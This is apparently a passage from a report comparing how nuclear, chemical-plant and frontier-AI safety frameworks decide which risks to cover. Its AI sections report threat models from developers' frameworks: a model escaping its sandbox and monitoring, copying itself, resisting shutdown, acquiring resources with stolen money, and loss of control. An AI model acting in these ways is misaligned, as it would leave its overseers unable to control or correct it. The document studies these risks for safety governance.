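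Teams have to leave out some combinations of causes. A section of plant with 100 possible causes of trouble has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, more than any team could discuss.

### How far the definitions differ

Primatech, a process safety consultancy, defines "credible" in its glossary as "Able to be believed. Possible even though rare." That definition excludes very little that is physically possible. Designers who protect vessels against excess pressure traditionally excluded little as well. *Evaluating Overpressure Scenario Credibility* (2024), a conference paper, reports that the conservative norm is to consider every overpressure scenario that can occur, however unlikely, but that engineers have increasingly taken likelihood into account.

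Bulletin 498, issued in 2005 by the Welding Research Council, an American engineering body, counts an event as credible if it happens more than once in 100,000 years, according to *Overpressure by System Design*, a presentation by Henry, a pressure-relief specialist. *Reference criteria for the identification of accident scenarios* (Tugnoli, Gyenes and colleagues, 2013) proposed that planners deciding what people may build near hazardous sites in Europe should not neglect any scenario expected at least once in a million years. CCPS lets each company choose its own threshold and warns that results from different organisations normally can't be compared directly.

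Suppose an accident has an expected frequency of three in a million per year. It is credible by Primatech's definition but not by the Welding Research Council's, and it is too frequent to neglect under the European planning threshold that Tugnoli and colleagues describe. A company using CCPS's method could classify it either way. The tests differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Welding Research Council's figure helps an engineer decide whether a vessel can do without a relief valve, while the European one helps a planner decide whether houses can stand next to the plant. Readers therefore learn little from the word "credible" in a safety document unless the document also gives the test.

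### Multiplying the layers

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often a scenario would get past every safeguard. The analyst starts with the frequency of the initiating event, the first thing to go wrong, and multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

f = F × p × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

*F* is the yearly frequency of the initiating event. *p* is the probability that any other necessary condition holds, such as people being present. Each *P* is the failure probability of one independent layer. CCPS works through the overflowing tank:

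| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The level controller fails | 0.1 per year |
| Wind, time of day and similar conditions allow the harm | 1 (assumed always) |
| The high-level interlock fails to stop the feed pump | 0.01 |
| The gas detector fails to shut the emergency valve | 0.1 |
| The building alarm and ventilation shut-off fail | 0.1 |
| The vapour harms people in the building | 0.00001 per year |

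The result is one accident in 100,000 years. That is the highest frequency the company in the example tolerates for an accident that could kill three people, so it would consider the scenario adequately managed. If the frequency were higher, the company could repeat the analysis with a more accurate method, add another layer of protection, accept the risk or stop the activity.

The calculated frequency only just meets the target, so the choice of inputs decides whether the tank passes. CCPS's published range for control loop failures runs from once a year to once in 100 years, and the calculation uses the middle value, 0.1 per year. At the high end of the range, the frequency would be ten times the target. The published figures for a blown gasket span a factor of 10,000. The interlock's failure probability of 0.01, however, is the pessimistic end of its reliability class, so the real interlock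 may be up to ten times more reliable.

Errors about independence are harder to spot. CCPS requires each layer to work regardless of what caused the trouble and whether the other layers have failed, but acknowledges that full independence is unachievable. A plant's layers share power supplies, maintenance staff, calibration instruments and vendors. Suppose the interlock in the example reads the same level sensor as the controller, and a faulty sensor causes one in ten of the controller's failures. The interlock cannot help in those cases, and the total frequency rises to about one in 9,000 per year, 11 times the target.

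The same layers can also protect against several causes. If somebody unloads a delivery into the wrong tank once in ten years, that is another scenario with the same frequency as the controller failure. Each scenario meets the target when analysed separately, but their combined frequency is twice the tolerable one. CCPS says that analysts typically don't correct for this when they work in powers of ten. The AEC's staff had the same problem when they set a limit for each reactor scenario instead of for the plant as a whole.

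Even so, a LOPA file lists the interlock, the gas detector and the alarm, so an auditor can check whether anyone still tests them. There is no such list for a scenario that a team has dismissed as not credible.

Engineers can also use layers of protection to make a scenario non-credible. Since 2008, the main American code for pressure vessels has let owners rely on instruments instead of a relief valve, under certain conditions, if they can show that no credible scenario would push the pressure too far above the vessel's limit. If a cause occurs once in ten years, the instruments must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands to reduce the scenario's frequency to the Welding Research Council's figure. Level 3, the highest reliability class in the American standard that Henry cites, covers instruments that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands, so only the best of them would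 qualify. Henry notes that the instruments' reliability depends on how often the plant tests them. If the tests lapse, the scenario can become credible again even if the plant's design hasn't changed.

Companies may also overrate such safeguards. In *Are your credits worthy*, Lay, Long and colleagues at OSHA warned that companies must make sure the safeguards they count on are robust enough to control the hazard.

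### Two failures at once

Under a rule process engineers call "double jeopardy", designers need not provide for unrelated failures that happen at the same time. The best-known version is in API Standard 521, the American Petroleum Institute's standard on relieving excess pressure, and covers two or more independent causes of overpressure. Causes are independent if no process, mechanical or electrical link connects them, or if enough time separates them.

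The standard offsets this leniency by requiring designers to size relief valves without counting on ordinary controls that would normally reduce the load.

Urząd Dozoru Technicznego's *Przeoczone zagrozenie* (2025), an article from Poland's technical inspectorate, shows how a small design change can affect the load a relief valve must handle. Two high-pressure supplies feed a vessel built for a much lower pressure. In one version, a separate device reduces the pressure of each supply. If one device sticks open, an alarm sounds and an operator can shut off that supply, so the relief valve only has to handle one. In the other version, a single controller operates the valves on both supplies, so one fault can open both and the relief valve must be large enough for two supplies. Both valves open from a single cause, though a reviewer who counted open valves might call it a double failure.

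Human errors can be linked as well. If a written procedure has the operator open three valves in one step, an operator who skips that step leaves all three shut through one mistake, not three.

When failures really are independent, the chance that two overlap depends mostly on how long the first one lasts. Suppose each of two devices fails once in ten years, and staff notice every failure immediately and repair it within a week. First failures then occur 0.2 times a year, and the chance that the other device fails during the repair is 0.1 × 7/365, or about 0.0019. Both devices are therefore down together about 0.00038 times a year, or once in 2,600 years.

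Now suppose one of the devices can fail without anyone noticing until the yearly test, typically a valve that should close in an emergency but has stuck open. Such a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so a valve that fails 0.1 times a year is broken 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5). The other device also fails 0.1 times a year, and 5% of those failures happen while the valve is broken. Both devices are therefore broken at once 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. That is about 13 times as often as with prompt repairs, although neither device fails more often.

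| How long faults last | Overlaps per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Both visible, repaired in four hours | 0.000009 | 110,000 years |
| Both visible, repaired in a week | 0.00038 | 2,600 years |
| One hidden until a yearly test | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Both hidden until a yearly test | 0.01 | 100 years |

The four-hour case comes from Urząd Dozoru Technicznego's article, which concludes that an overlap this rare is a reason to drop the scenario. The overlap's frequency is just below the Welding Research Council bulletin's cut-off of one in 100,000 per year. With these failure rates, any repair longer than about four and a half hours puts it above the cut-off. An engineer could therefore use the double-jeopardy rule to drop a pair of failures that would count as credible under the bulletin.

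Testing the hidden valve monthly instead of yearly would also reduce overlaps to about 0.0004 a year, close to the figure for a one-week repair.

The written rules have allowed for hidden faults since 2014, when API Standard 521 told designers to treat a hidden fault as a condition that already exists, not as one of the two causes in double jeopardy. CCPS limited its definition of double jeopardy to independent initiating events and failures that have been revealed. Its parent body, AIChE, says in a summary of the same guidance that analysing simultaneous failures is sometimes "valid and even necessary". Some teams still apply the older slogan to any scenario with two failures, and so discard hidden faults, which are the most likely to coincide with something else.

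Experts also disagree about how to treat coincidences between visible failures. Process Improvement Institute, a training and consulting firm, calls truly simultaneous failures "rare indeed" and estimates their frequency at around one in 10,000 per year. That is ten times the Welding Research Council's limit for a credible event, although other safeguards would normally still have to fail before anyone came to harm. The firm still advises teams to discuss such combinations when somebody raises them, reasoning that an example people can think of has probably already happened somewhere. People can also imagine accidents that have never happened, but discussing one takes only a few minutes.

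Nigel Hyatt, who wrote a 2003 guide to hazard analysis, pointed out that some pair of failures may be quite likely even if every particular pair is very unlikely. A plant with 100 devices like those in the example, each failing once in ten years and taking a week to repair, would have almost two overlapping failures a year. Most would be harmless, and the team could not know in advance which pair to expect. For such a plant, general protection such as a strong vessel or a large relief valve is more useful than a longer list of pairs.

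The 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in West Virginia involved several of these problems. Operators started up a unit without first filling a vessel, the residue treater, with solvent, and other errors sent it a feed that was too concentrated. Process Improvement Institute treats these as two initiating events. Staff had also bypassed the temperature interlock, and the relief valve was too small for the runaway reaction. The two events had different causes, but both happened during the same start-up, when tired staff are more likely to make mistakes. An analyst who multiplied their average yearly rates would have underestimated the chance of both happening on the same day.

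According to ARIA, the French government's accident database, multiple failures caused a quarter of the accidents since 2016 that harmed people and property at industrial sites requiring government authorisation or registration. The figure includes failures with a shared cause, which the double-jeopardy rule doesn't cover, so it doesn't measure how often the rule is wrong. But a team that dismisses every scenario with two failures would miss a large share of real accidents.

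### The EPA's prescribed worst case

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires companies to analyse a worst-case release, however unlikely it is. The requirement is part of its Risk Management Program, which covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance. EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* defines this release in terms of the largest quantity that could escape when a vessel or process line fails. Because the company looks for the release that would endanger people at the greatest distance, it may have to analyse every covered process.

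The rule also sets most of the conditions. Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* lists the maximum stored quantity, the worst weather and, for gases, complete release in ten minutes. A rail tanker holding 90 tonnes of chlorine would therefore empty at 9 tonnes a minute. The company cannot argue that its tanker is too well made to rupture, although the AEC accepted that argument when it left the rupture of reactor vessels out of the maximum credible accident.

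The company has to calculate how far the harm from its worst-case release would reach and report the result, which lets local emergency planners prepare, but it does not have to build a plant that could survive the release. EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed and documented* explains that a process can qualify for Program 1, the lightest set of requirements, only if its worst-case release would not reach any public receptor, such as a home or a school. A release that the company considers almost impossible can therefore increase what it has to do about ordinary accidents.

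Most accidents would do less harm than the worst case, so the EPA also requires an "alternative" scenario. It must be more likely than the worst case and must reach people off the site, unless no such scenario exists. SCDHEC's *Accidental Releases*, a page from South Carolina's environmental regulator, gives a transfer hose leak as an example. A company analyses one alternative scenario for each toxic substance and one for all its flammable substances together. A site with five toxic substances would submit one worst case and five alternatives.

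Companies have much more freedom with the alternative scenario. EPA's *Calculating release rates and quantities for alternative release scenarios* confirms that the rule does not prescribe an exact method for calculating the size of the release. The company has to consider its accidents over the past five years and the failures its hazard analysis identified, but it chooses the scenario. The only requirement on likelihood is that the scenario be more likely than the worst case, so a very unlikely accident could qualify.

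### Reference scenarios in European planning

European governments choose accident scenarios to decide how close homes and other buildings may be to a hazardous site. European Union law requires them to take safety distances into account but does not prescribe a method. Tugnoli and colleagues found that the choice of scenarios strongly affects the result, so two authorities assessing similar plants can set different distances.

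Planners in some countries, including Italy, drop scenarios whose frequency is below a cut-off set between one in 100 million and one in a million per year. Several other European approaches do not allow frequency cut-offs.

Tugnoli and colleagues proposed a middle way. Their method starts with a generic list of accidents for each type of equipment. Analysts extend it using accident databases, safety reports from similar plants, technical standards and a simplified HAZOP. They then sort the scenarios into those that planners should consider, those that planners may consider under national rules, and those they may reasonably leave out. Four tests determine the result:

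| Test | Should be considered | May be left out, depending on national rules | May reasonably be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least once in a million years, or already seen at least twice | Rarer than that | Never on frequency alone |
| Severity | Fireballs, toxic clouds, large vapour explosions | Only local fires or confined explosions | Never on severity alone |
| Time to respond | Seconds, or a large, fast release | Minutes to hours, with some chance to act | Small fires that staff can control |
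| Safeguards | Procedures or active devices | Passive barriers, such as a containment wall | The design removes the hazard |

Low frequency can put a scenario into the optional group but never excludes it. A scenario that has occurred more than once stays on the list even if its calculated frequency is below one in a million. This guards against a faulty model, but only after the accidents have happened. The 2005 vapour explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England showed that this protection can come very late.

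The method is also stricter about safeguards than LOPA. Tugnoli and colleagues argue that alarms, interlocks and procedures make an accident rarer but cannot prevent it, so planners should not drop a scenario because a plant has them. All three layers on the CCPS tank depend on devices that have to act. Under the company's LOPA, the overflow is adequately managed at one in 100,000 per year. A European planner using this method would still consider the overflow, because that frequency is ten times the threshold and the release could form a toxic cloud.

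### Who makes the judgement

A hazard team knows its plant better than any regulator does, and can find a bad valve layout or an awkward procedure that no general rule would mention. But the team's employer pays for any safeguard the team recommends, and outsiders might never question the scenarios the team leaves out.

H2tools (2025), a hydrogen safety website, describes a process safety coordinator who joined a new company and sat in on the five-yearly review of its hazard analysis. Because each required several failures, the team was discarding many scenarios that she thought it should include. The team leader told her that the site had worked this way for years and that none of its many auditors and government inspectors had challenged the practice. This single case doesn't show how common the practice is, but it does show that inspections can miss it, perhaps because an inspector who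 reads the finished study sees only the scenarios that the team kept.

The EPA's worst case removes that discretion. An inspector can compare the reported quantity with the size of the largest tank without knowing how likely the tank is to fail. The resulting scenario is cruder, and shows how far the harm could reach but not which valve to replace. Such a rule therefore works better for requiring plants to analyse and report their worst case than for requiring them to withstand it. Building every chemical plant to survive its worst case would be far more expensive, and many plants could do so only by keeping less of the substance on site.

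Prescribed cases also omit some scenarios. The EPA's worst case covers only listed substances, which did not include the ammonium nitrate that exploded at West, Texas, in 2013, and it assumes that only one vessel or line fails. The alternative scenario draws on the company's hazard analysis, so it may also omit failures that the analysis team dismissed as double jeopardy (two independent failures at once).

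## How AI developers decide which risks their frameworks cover

Hazard teams at chemical plants consider accidents one at a time. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, screen whole areas of capability, such as skill at hacking or designing pathogens. A developer that excludes an area also excludes every accident that the capability could cause, however likely.

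### OpenAI's five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, gives the company's test for inclusion. OpenAI starts with what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. A capability then becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

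| Criterion | What OpenAI means by it |
|---|---|
| Plausible | It is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model in the area would create severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI |
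| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

In a footnote, OpenAI sets the severity threshold described above at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It adds that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

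Of OpenAI's five criteria, "plausible" is the closest to the engineers' "credible", but it is much easier to satisfy because it requires a causal path and sets no minimum frequency. A station blackout has a causal path whether it happens once in 100,000 years or once in 100 billion. Under this criterion alone, OpenAI could not exclude a risk for being unlikely, which is the usual reason for excluding an accident from a reactor's design basis.

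When the criteria include no frequency, whether a risk is covered depends more on the severity threshold. Suppose one misuse of AI has a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 500 people, and another has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 5,000. The smaller disaster has an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, a thousand times the larger one's 0.05. Yet only the larger one reaches OpenAI's threshold, so the company could track it and leave the smaller one to its other safety work. Nobody has reliable frequencies for real AI risks, which may be why the criteria omit them.

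OpenAI considers likelihood once a risk area is on its list. Before it releases a model that has reached a threshold, it assesses how likely severe harm would be with its safeguards in place, to judge whether they are good enough. Nuclear regulators use frequency at an earlier step, to choose which accidents a plant must withstand.

### The three areas on the list

Biological and chemical weapons fit the criteria most easily. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from ideation to release, and has expert-written tests covering all of them. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold includes the net-new criterion. OpenAI measures chemical capability less directly. It considers biological weapons potentially more severe and uses the biological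 tests as indicators for the whole category. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology might therefore stay below the threshold.

Criminals broke into computers long before 2021, so cyberattacks count as net new under OpenAI's framework only because of changes in their scale, their cost or who could carry them out. OpenAI's High threshold concerns models that remove the bottlenecks limiting how many attacks people can mount. OpenAI also worries that a model able to get past its sandbox (an isolated environment for running it) and its monitoring might prevent the company from tracking or reducing any other risk. Nuclear engineers would call this a common-cause failure.

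Self-improvement is a more awkward fit, because speeding up AI research does no direct harm. The harm would come later, if new capabilities arrived faster than the company's oversight could adapt. OpenAI separated self-improvement from an older category called model autonomy because it saw a distinct, plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk in a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". It proposes to measure this risk by the pace of research. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can keep this up for several months. That would show that research had sped up, but would provide little evidence about the harm that followed.

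Including a risk in a framework can be expensive for the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated the company's three new models High for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for self-improvement. On 7 August the company determined that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then applied its strictest security to all work involving Astra and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and many jobs stayed paused while staff moved them to more secure systems.

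By 1 September, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. No result on a persuasion test could trigger similar measures under this framework.

Including a risk in a framework does not settle how strictly the developer treats it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online forum critique, pointed out that cyberattacks were the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. It also noted that OpenAI had written almost nothing in the framework about the tests and had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

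### Nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories, the areas it studies without setting thresholds. Nuclear weapons easily meet the severity criterion, but OpenAI gives two reasons for the move. First, the expertise needed to build a working weapon is largely classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, which amounts to failing the "measurable" criterion. Second, a weapon-maker would face physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. This second reason concerns likelihood and is the closest OpenAI comes to calling a scenario not credible, though it gives no probability.

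The physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon should last longer than the secrecy around how to build one. Fissile material would still be hard to get no matter how capable the model is, but a model might work out some of the classified knowledge for itself, and a company without access to that knowledge might not notice. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and plans to consult the US government on how to assess the risk.

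The argument from physical barriers also doesn't cover radiological weapons, which need no fissile material and can spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives. OpenAI calls nuclear and radiological risks related but distinct. It prioritizes nuclear research because it expects nuclear harm to be much more severe, not because radiological weapons are hard to build.

The old model autonomy category also covered a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI moved these abilities to a Research Category because it considered the threat models too immature for the scrutiny that tracked risks receive. The new category excludes models that use a tracked capability, so a model that spread by hacking would fall under the cyberattack category. That leaves models that do severe harm while spreading in other ways, such as by renting servers with stolen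 money. This definition avoids counting the same risk twice, but developers looking for a mature threat model then have to find one among the less obvious routes.

### Why persuasion came off the list

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, rather than moving it to the research list, because it judged that persuasion falls outside its definition of severe harm. A propaganda campaign that changed the result of a national election might not directly cause deaths, grave injuries or large financial losses, so it could fall outside that definition no matter how many voters it reached.

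The other criteria do not clearly rule persuasion out. OpenAI already had tests for it, and rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion in December 2024. The 2025 framework dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, which the company said had played no operational part in its work. Propaganda existed before AI, as did hacking, which the framework covers, but OpenAI's definition lets an old harm count as new if AI makes it larger or cheaper to cause. Persuasion less easily meets the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because people can change their minds again, though a country can't easily rerun an election.

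Persuasion arguably meets even the severity criterion, which requires only one plausible threat model that would lead to severe harm. Radio broadcasts, for example, urged on the killers in the 1994 Rwandan genocide, in which hundreds of thousands of people died. Researchers disagree about how much the broadcasts added to the killing, and nobody has shown that an AI model would make such incitement more effective. But OpenAI did not explain why a scenario of this kind would not meet its definition.

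OpenAI also argued that many of the remedies lie with society as a whole, and pointed to its support for laws in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. A capability threshold may be the wrong tool if testing a model before release reveals little about whether people will use it for influence campaigns.

OpenAI returned to this argument in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. There it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For harmful manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory, it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for models that run on OpenAI's own servers, where staff can watch for misuse, but monitoring would not help with a model that anyone can download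 and run privately.

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have still been in force in early December 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework, it said that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September it judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds. In August it had said it needed a broader approach than the current framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes how the company contains and monitors its models from research to public release, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement list of risks.

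### Other developers and the EU Code

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

OpenAI credits Meta with part of its test. In February 2025, two months before OpenAI's revision, Meta (2025) limited its framework to outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept most of the wording, but replaced "catastrophic" with a numerical severity threshold and made "measurable" a separate criterion. Meta had included a version of this under "plausible", which required a threat scenario that Meta could define and simulate. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our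 Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a broader version in April 2026. The three areas in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now include loss of control but not persuasion.

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Its examples, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, were on the same scale as OpenAI's later threshold. Version 2.2, the 2025 policy on METR's list, had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic was investigating whether it also needed one for cyberattacks.

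Anthropic also left out persuasion, arguing that nobody yet understood the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Better research on how models persuade people could therefore overcome Anthropic's objection, but it would overcome OpenAI's only if it showed that persuasion could lead to thousands of deaths or enormous economic losses.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the lowest capability a model would need to play a part in them. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind did not put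 a number on "severe", so its staff can count political harm, but outsiders have less basis for objecting if they don't.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in their most advanced models: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for other "systemic" risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so a manipulated election could qualify even if nobody died.

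| Framework | Nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Studied, no thresholds | Thresholds | Left out |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Listed, no tiers of their own | Tiers | Listed, no tiers |
| Meta, version 2 (2026) | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Thresholds | Under investigation | Left out |
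| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Thresholds | Thresholds | Threshold |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |

All six frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, but they differ on other risks. The developers are assessing similar models and drawing on much the same research, so the differences probably come more from how each developer defines severe harm than from evidence about what AI can do.

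The Code resembles the EPA's worst-case rule for chemical plants. A developer that signs cannot drop manipulation from its assessment by judging it unlikely or not deadly enough, but it has considerable freedom in how it carries out the assessment. OpenAI lists manipulation because of the Code, and has so far committed to monitoring and further research.

### Beside the nuclear and chemical tests

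| Question | Nuclear reactors | Chemical plants | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it happen? | Regulators may leave out possible accidents | Teams drop physically impossible scenarios | "Plausible": a causal pathway exists |
| How often? | Cut-offs such as 1 in 10 million a year for nearby hazards | Cut-offs such as 1 in 100,000 a year, or the company's own | No figure |
| How bad? | Radiation dose above a limit | Harm beyond the site, for the EPA's scenarios | OpenAI: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
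| How many failures at once? | One, after the accident begins | One, unless the failures are linked or hidden | No rule |
| Can people respond in time? | No general test | A factor in Tugnoli and colleagues' method | "Instantaneous or irremediable" |
| Can anyone test for it? | No test | No test | "Measurable" |
| Could it happen without the technology? | No test | No test | "Net new" |

Two of OpenAI's criteria have no close counterpart in the other fields, and one of them is that a risk must be measurable. Engineers can put an accident on their list without having a way to test for it. American regulators made plants plan for a broken cooling pipe years before the Idaho tests suggested that emergency water might not reach the core. Under OpenAI's criterion, a risk that nobody can test for stays off the main list, so the least understood risks are the most likely to be missing. The company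 has a practical reason for the criterion, since it cannot tell when to act on a threshold that nobody can test. Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, and built a replacement from 20 newer flaws.

"Net new" means new compared with what people could do without frontier AI. A chemical company can't leave a chlorine release off its list even if the factory next door could cause one too. The comparison makes more sense for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from the model. It is less useful for accidents such as a model escaping control, which could not happen without AI and so are always new. OpenAI gives 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, as an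 example of a baseline year. If the baseline moved forward every year, a developer could compare each model with the one before and find that each added only a little.

OpenAI makes a similar comparison when it sets safeguards. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, whereas a chemical plant's owner could not weaken a relief valve because a competitor had removed one. OpenAI must announce any relaxation, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

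### Who compares AI risks with nuclear accidents

No developer appears to have cited design-basis practice as its reason for excluding a risk. OpenAI used its own criteria and definitions to justify its decisions on nuclear weapons and persuasion, and said that Meta had influenced the criteria. For its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI names several other influences, including ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI systems), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, and METR's proposal. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

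Developers borrow from nuclear safety when they write about protection. OpenAI used the phrase "defense in depth" in August 2026 for the layers of isolation around its research systems, and in November for the whole process from research to release. In September it wrote that safety cases for AI might not match the rigour of those for nuclear power. There too, OpenAI was discussing how to show that a model is safe, not arguing for a shorter list of risks.

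Researchers outside the companies had made the comparison earlier. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers write safety cases, partly because these were already common in aviation and nuclear power. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, drew on liability rules for nuclear accidents and rules for aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose fuller safety documentation and clearer accountability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of the foundations of AI safety cases, quotes Buhl and colleagues and another research team justifying the method by its use in safety-critical industries. These proposals would have developers give more evidence about the risks they cover, so they do not by themselves support using nuclear practice to defend leaving risks out.

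## The case for excluding scenarios by stated criteria

Defenders of exclusion usually argue first that no team can study every combination of failures, so every analysis stops somewhere. They think engineers should state where they stop and why, then focus on the scenarios that remain.

### Where the hours and money go

*Nuclear Power Regulation* (Nichols and Wildavsky, 1987) describes how the NRC's requirements outgrew its staff. One official had to inspect two construction sites with a combined 7,500 workers, and said he could not have looked at even 1% of the work. Requirements multiplied after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. NRC officials later admitted to Congress that they were completing only about 30% of their required inspections.

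Reactor vendors made a similar complaint in the 1960s. General Electric told the AEC that carefully studying many accidents, weighted by probability, could "buy" more safety than building a containment for a meltdown. Its executive Robert Richards considered a meltdown credible only in a natural disaster. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought excessive caution had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs", according to Wellock. He wanted regulators to compare the risks and benefits of all technologies and ask "How safe is safe enough?"

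Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, apply the argument to the sudden, complete break of a reactor's largest cooling pipe. They estimate that protecting against it costs hundreds of millions of dollars over a plant's life, although no commercial reactor has had such a break in more than 20,000 reactor-years of operation. They would rather the money went to managing ageing equipment, better monitoring and cybersecurity. But their preferred uses also include returning value to shareholders, which would not improve safety.

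OpenAI defends its high severity threshold in similar terms, and its containment of Astra shows that it spends heavily on a risk it tracks. But there is no public evidence that dropping persuasion freed any of that money or staff time, so the argument from limited attention is incomplete.

### One severe event in place of many

A bounding event is a severe accident that designers use to cover a range of milder ones. According to Weaver and colleagues, early regulators reasoned that a plant that could withstand the largest pipe break could withstand any realistic pipe failure. Emergency pumps that can replace the water lost through the largest pipe can also keep up with a smaller leak, whatever caused it. Designers therefore did not have to list every weld and elbow that might crack.

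Design margins can also protect a plant against an event worse than the one its designers chose. In July 2007 an earthquake of magnitude 6.6 struck close to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a Japanese plant with seven reactors. In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake shook the two reactors at North Anna in Virginia. At both plants, the ground moved more than twice as violently as the design assumed:

| Plant | Design value (horizontal acceleration) | Measured | Ratio |
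|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, unit 1 | 0.28 g | 0.69 g | 2.5 |
| North Anna, structures on rock | 0.12 g | 0.26 g | 2.2 |

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa the running reactors shut down safely. A transformer caught fire, some slightly radioactive water reached the sea, and the plant produced no power for almost two years, but no reactor core was damaged. Weaver and colleagues report that inspections at North Anna showed safety equipment had stayed within its limits, and that the NRC allowed a restart.

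The plants had strength to spare because engineers make pessimistic assumptions at several steps. American rules, for example, require designers to combine the forces of an earthquake with those of an accident, so a plant that suffers only the earthquake has strength in reserve.

The two cases are better evidence for margins than for cut-offs. A design earthquake is supposed to be very rare, yet shaking at both plants exceeded the design level within a few decades of opening. If the designers had built the plants to withstand only the shaking they estimated, the outcome could have been much worse.

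Margins also protect only against the kind of load they were designed for. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the shaking reached 0.56 g, against a design value of about 0.45 g for some components, and Weaver and colleagues conclude from the available evidence that it did not break the main cooling pipes. The tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, and extra strength against shaking could not have kept the water out. A larger accident is also not always worse in every respect. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood several small failures, which preparing for the largest pipe break had not taught them to recognise.

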